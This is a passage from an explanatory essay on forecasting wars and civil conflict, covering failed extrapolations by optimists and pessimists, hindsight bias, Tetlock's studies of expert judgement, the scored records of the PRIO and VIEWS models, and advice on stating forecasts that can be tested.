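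Watts and colleagues said their forecasts would be wrong only if the conditions that favour peace suffered reversals on the scale of the Great Depression, or if future wars had different causes from past ones. No such reversal in income or trade has happened, so the model is probably at fault. One likely gap is proxy war, which they left out because governments hide their support for foreign rebels. The researchers warned that more proxy war would make civil wars more common and deadlier. Outside powers have since armed or fought alongside the parties in several of the worst wars, including Sudan's. The Denver tool also assumed smooth economic growth and very few transitions to democracy, so the researchers expected their projections of civil conflict to be too low.

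RAND's *Better Defense Planning Could Use Statistics to Try to See into the Future* (2022) describes a later model that gave a small but increasing risk of war between states up to 2040, concentrated in Eurasia and the Middle East. The article appeared eight months after Russia invaded Ukraine, so that war does not count as a successful prediction. The fighting between Israel and Iran in 2025, and between the United States and Iran in 2026, is better evidence for the model. Its highest rate of conflict occurred in a scenario where the United States abandons its alliances and brings its forces home.

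Some researchers now see a lasting change in the opposite direction. In 2025 Rustad told PRIO that the rise in violence was "not just a spike – it’s a structural shift". She may be right, but she had about as many years of rising violence as evidence as the optimists of 2005 had of falling violence. The death toll also depends heavily on a few wars. Russia's war in Ukraine caused about 62% of the world's battle deaths in 2025, so a lasting ceasefire there could more than halve the total.

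### Forecasts of disaster

Pessimists have extrapolated just as badly. In 1937 British defence planners multiplied the casualties per ton of bombs in the German raids of the First World War by the tonnage they expected in a new war. They concluded that sixty days of bombing could kill 600,000 people. German bombing killed about 60,000 British civilians in the whole of the Second World War.

Nine countries have nuclear weapons, fewer than either optimists or pessimists expected in the 1960s. Five countries had them by 1964, with a new one joining about every five years. According to the Economics Observatory, optimists at the time expected that rate to continue, which would have meant about 17 nuclear powers by 2025. Pessimists assumed every country able to build the weapons would do so, which would have meant about 50.

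The novelist and physicist C. P. Snow told American scientists in 1960 that some nuclear bombs were certain to go off within ten years unless governments restricted nuclear arms. None did, except in tests. However, governments banned most kinds of nuclear test in 1963 and agreed a treaty against the spread of the weapons in 1968, so Snow could reply that they had imposed restrictions. Such warnings are meant to prevent what they predict, so when the disaster doesn't happen, it is hard to tell whether the danger was exaggerated or people acted in time.

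The biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". He extrapolated from the growth of population and of the food supply. Famines killed millions of people that decade, but far fewer than he predicted, because harvests grew faster than he expected.

In 2002 the astronomer Martin Rees predicted that bioterror or "bioerror", meaning an accident, would cause a million casualties in a single event, within a six-month period starting no later than the end of 2020. Pinker bet against him in 2017. Covid-19 caused far more than a million casualties in 2020. Rees was right if the virus escaped from a laboratory rather than spreading naturally from animals, but scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about which happened. The bet's terms set the size and date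 of the event but relied on its cause being known.

### Which forecasts people remember

These examples don't show how often forecasts from trends fail, because people remember a forecast mostly when something dramatic proves it wrong. Suppose that in each of ten decades a different writer gives a 10% chance of a great war within ten years, and one such war breaks out. Taken together, the ten forecasts were exactly right, but people will remember only the writer who made one just before the war, and will think that writer complacent. Angell's reputation suffered in roughly this way, although he had not forecast peace. The Economics Observatory suggests that the same may happen to Pinker, who never called the decline of violence inevitable.

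Knowing the outcome also makes it seem more predictable than it was. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students how likely various results of the trips were. Afterwards they asked the students to recall their answers. If the students believed something had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they had. The alliances and naval race before 1914 now look like obvious warnings of war, but bond investors knew about both and were still surprised when it came.

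The remedy for both problems is to collect a large number of forecasts before anyone knows the results, and then score them all.

### Forecasting months and years ahead

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested expert forecasts for about two decades from the mid-1980s. He asked nearly 300 experts on politics and economics for tens of thousands of probabilities, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). On average the experts did little better than guessing, and worse than simple formulas that extended recent trends. About 15% of the things they called impossible or nearly impossible happened. Experts who explained everything with one big idea were the least accurate, particularly when they made long-range forecasts in their own field. Buckle reasoned in much the same way when he traced the decline of war to the growth of knowledge.

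Forecasters did better in later tournaments. From 2011 Tetlock's team recruited thousands of volunteers and found that some, known as superforecasters, were consistently accurate. But most of the questions were about events less than a year away.

Statistical models can also predict a good deal about civil conflict. In 2011 researchers at PRIO published yearly probabilities of conflict for every country up to 2050, based on poverty, education, population, ethnic composition and past conflicts. A decade later PRIO compared them with what happened between 2010 and 2018. Counting a probability of at least 50% as a prediction of conflict, the model predicted 30% of conflicts, with a false-alarm rate of 0.6%. With the threshold at 30%, it predicted nearly 70%, with a false-alarm rate of 3.5%. In a year with 30 countries in conflict and 140 at peace, the lower threshold would correctly identify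 about 21 of the 30 and wrongly flag about five of the 140.

The model was good at identifying which countries were prone to civil war, and it correctly predicted a conflict in Burkina Faso in 2015. It was much worse at predicting when a conflict would start, and it missed the wars in Libya and Syria that followed the sudden uprisings of the Arab Spring. Syria counts as one miss among many in the score, although the war there killed more people than most of the correctly predicted conflicts put together.

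The same model did badly on the global trend. Håvard Hegre and his colleagues, who built it, forecast that the share of countries with an internal conflict would fall from about 15% in 2009 to 7% in 2050. In 2025, 35 countries had a conflict on their territory, or about 18%, though this figure includes conflicts between states. A model can rank countries well for a decade and still get the direction of the global trend wrong.

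PRIO and Uppsala University run VIEWS, a system that uses machine learning to produce monthly forecasts of conflict deaths up to three years ahead. For 2026 it forecast the most battle deaths in Ukraine, Israel and Palestine, Sudan, Pakistan and Nigeria, according to ReliefWeb's *AI model warns of deadliest conflict zones in 2026*. All of these places already had serious conflicts in 2025. Such forecasts are useful to aid agencies, but much of their accuracy comes from the tendency of wars to continue from one month to the next.

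The VIEWS team has organised competitions to find out how much more forecasters can predict. In the first, teams forecast how violence in African countries would change in each month from October 2020 to March 2021, so nobody could score well merely by knowing where the wars were. The average of all the entries clearly beat the individual models. A second challenge, for the year from July 2024, asked for a range of possible death tolls with a probability for each, because a single best guess does not show the small chance of a catastrophic escalation. One of the benchmarks teams had to beat reused each country's recent record.

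### From a few years to a century

Skill at this range says little about 2100, because knowledge of the present loses its value with time. Suppose a country in conflict has an 80% chance of being in conflict a year later, and a country at peace has a 4% chance. If those odds never change, a forecaster who knows only where the conflicts are today would give these probabilities:

| Years ahead | Country now in conflict | Country now at peace |
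|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 4% |
| 5 | 38% | 12% |
| 10 | 22% | 16% |
| 20 | 17% | 17% |

Knowing which countries are in conflict today does not help predict which will be in conflict twenty years from now, so a forecast that far ahead can only use the long-run average of 17%. That average holds only if the yearly odds stay the same. If the chance that a peaceful country falls into conflict rose from 4% to 6%, the long-run average would rise to 23%. Among 140 peaceful countries, this would mean about three more new conflicts a year, which would be easy to mistake for bad luck at first. A forecaster could therefore have an excellent record over one or two years and still be badly wrong about the century.

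Knowledge of slow-moving conditions stays useful for longer. Poverty and weak government persist for decades, which is partly why PRIO's model could identify the vulnerable countries so far ahead. Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of up to 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. Experts can therefore forecast some political questions with skill over 25 years, and it would be worth finding out which others they can.

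World wars are poor candidates for forecasting because nobody has had practice at predicting them. Modellers of civil conflict can find and correct their mistakes because dozens of these conflicts occur each year. Accurate short-range forecasts could still help prevent a world war by warning governments that a particular crisis was about to escalate.

### How to state a forecast that can fail

Watts and colleagues' forecast is vague because "relatively short-lived" could mean three years or fifteen. It would have been easier to judge if it had specified an event, a date, a source and a probability, for example "There is a 75% chance that the figures Uppsala publishes in 2026 will show fewer countries with a civil conflict in 2025 than in 2015."

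Naming the edition of the data is important because later editions revise the counts, which could change the result of a close bet. PRIO first reported about 129,000 battle deaths for 2024 in conflicts involving states. A year later Rustad ranked 2024 above 2025, which had about 153,000, so the 2024 figure must have risen by at least 24,000. She also described the 65 conflicts of 2025 as six more than in any earlier year, which implies that the count for 2024, originally 61, has fallen to 59 or fewer.

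Forecasters should also list their exceptions beforehand. Someone who claims that rich countries do not fight should say, before a war breaks out, which countries count as rich. Forecasters should fix the date too, which Turchin failed to do because he described the timing of his 2010 forecast differently at different times.

Even a well-stated probability can only be tested against many cases. PRIO's model gave the United States roughly a 10% chance of civil conflict in every year from 2010. If that was correct and the years were independent, there was still a 39% chance of nine peaceful years in a row, so the absence of a conflict up to 2018 shows very little about whether the model was right. To check it, researchers would need to collect every case in which the model gave about 10%, across all countries and years, and see whether conflict occurred in about one in ten.

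A forecaster of world war will never have enough cases to work from, but can say what would change the forecast. Watts and colleagues recommend watching five things: shifts in power between rivals, new and serious territorial claims, trade as a share of GDP, recent transitions to democracy, and economic growth. If forecasters state in advance how far each would have to move to change the forecast, and what the new probability would be, readers can hold them to account long before 2100.
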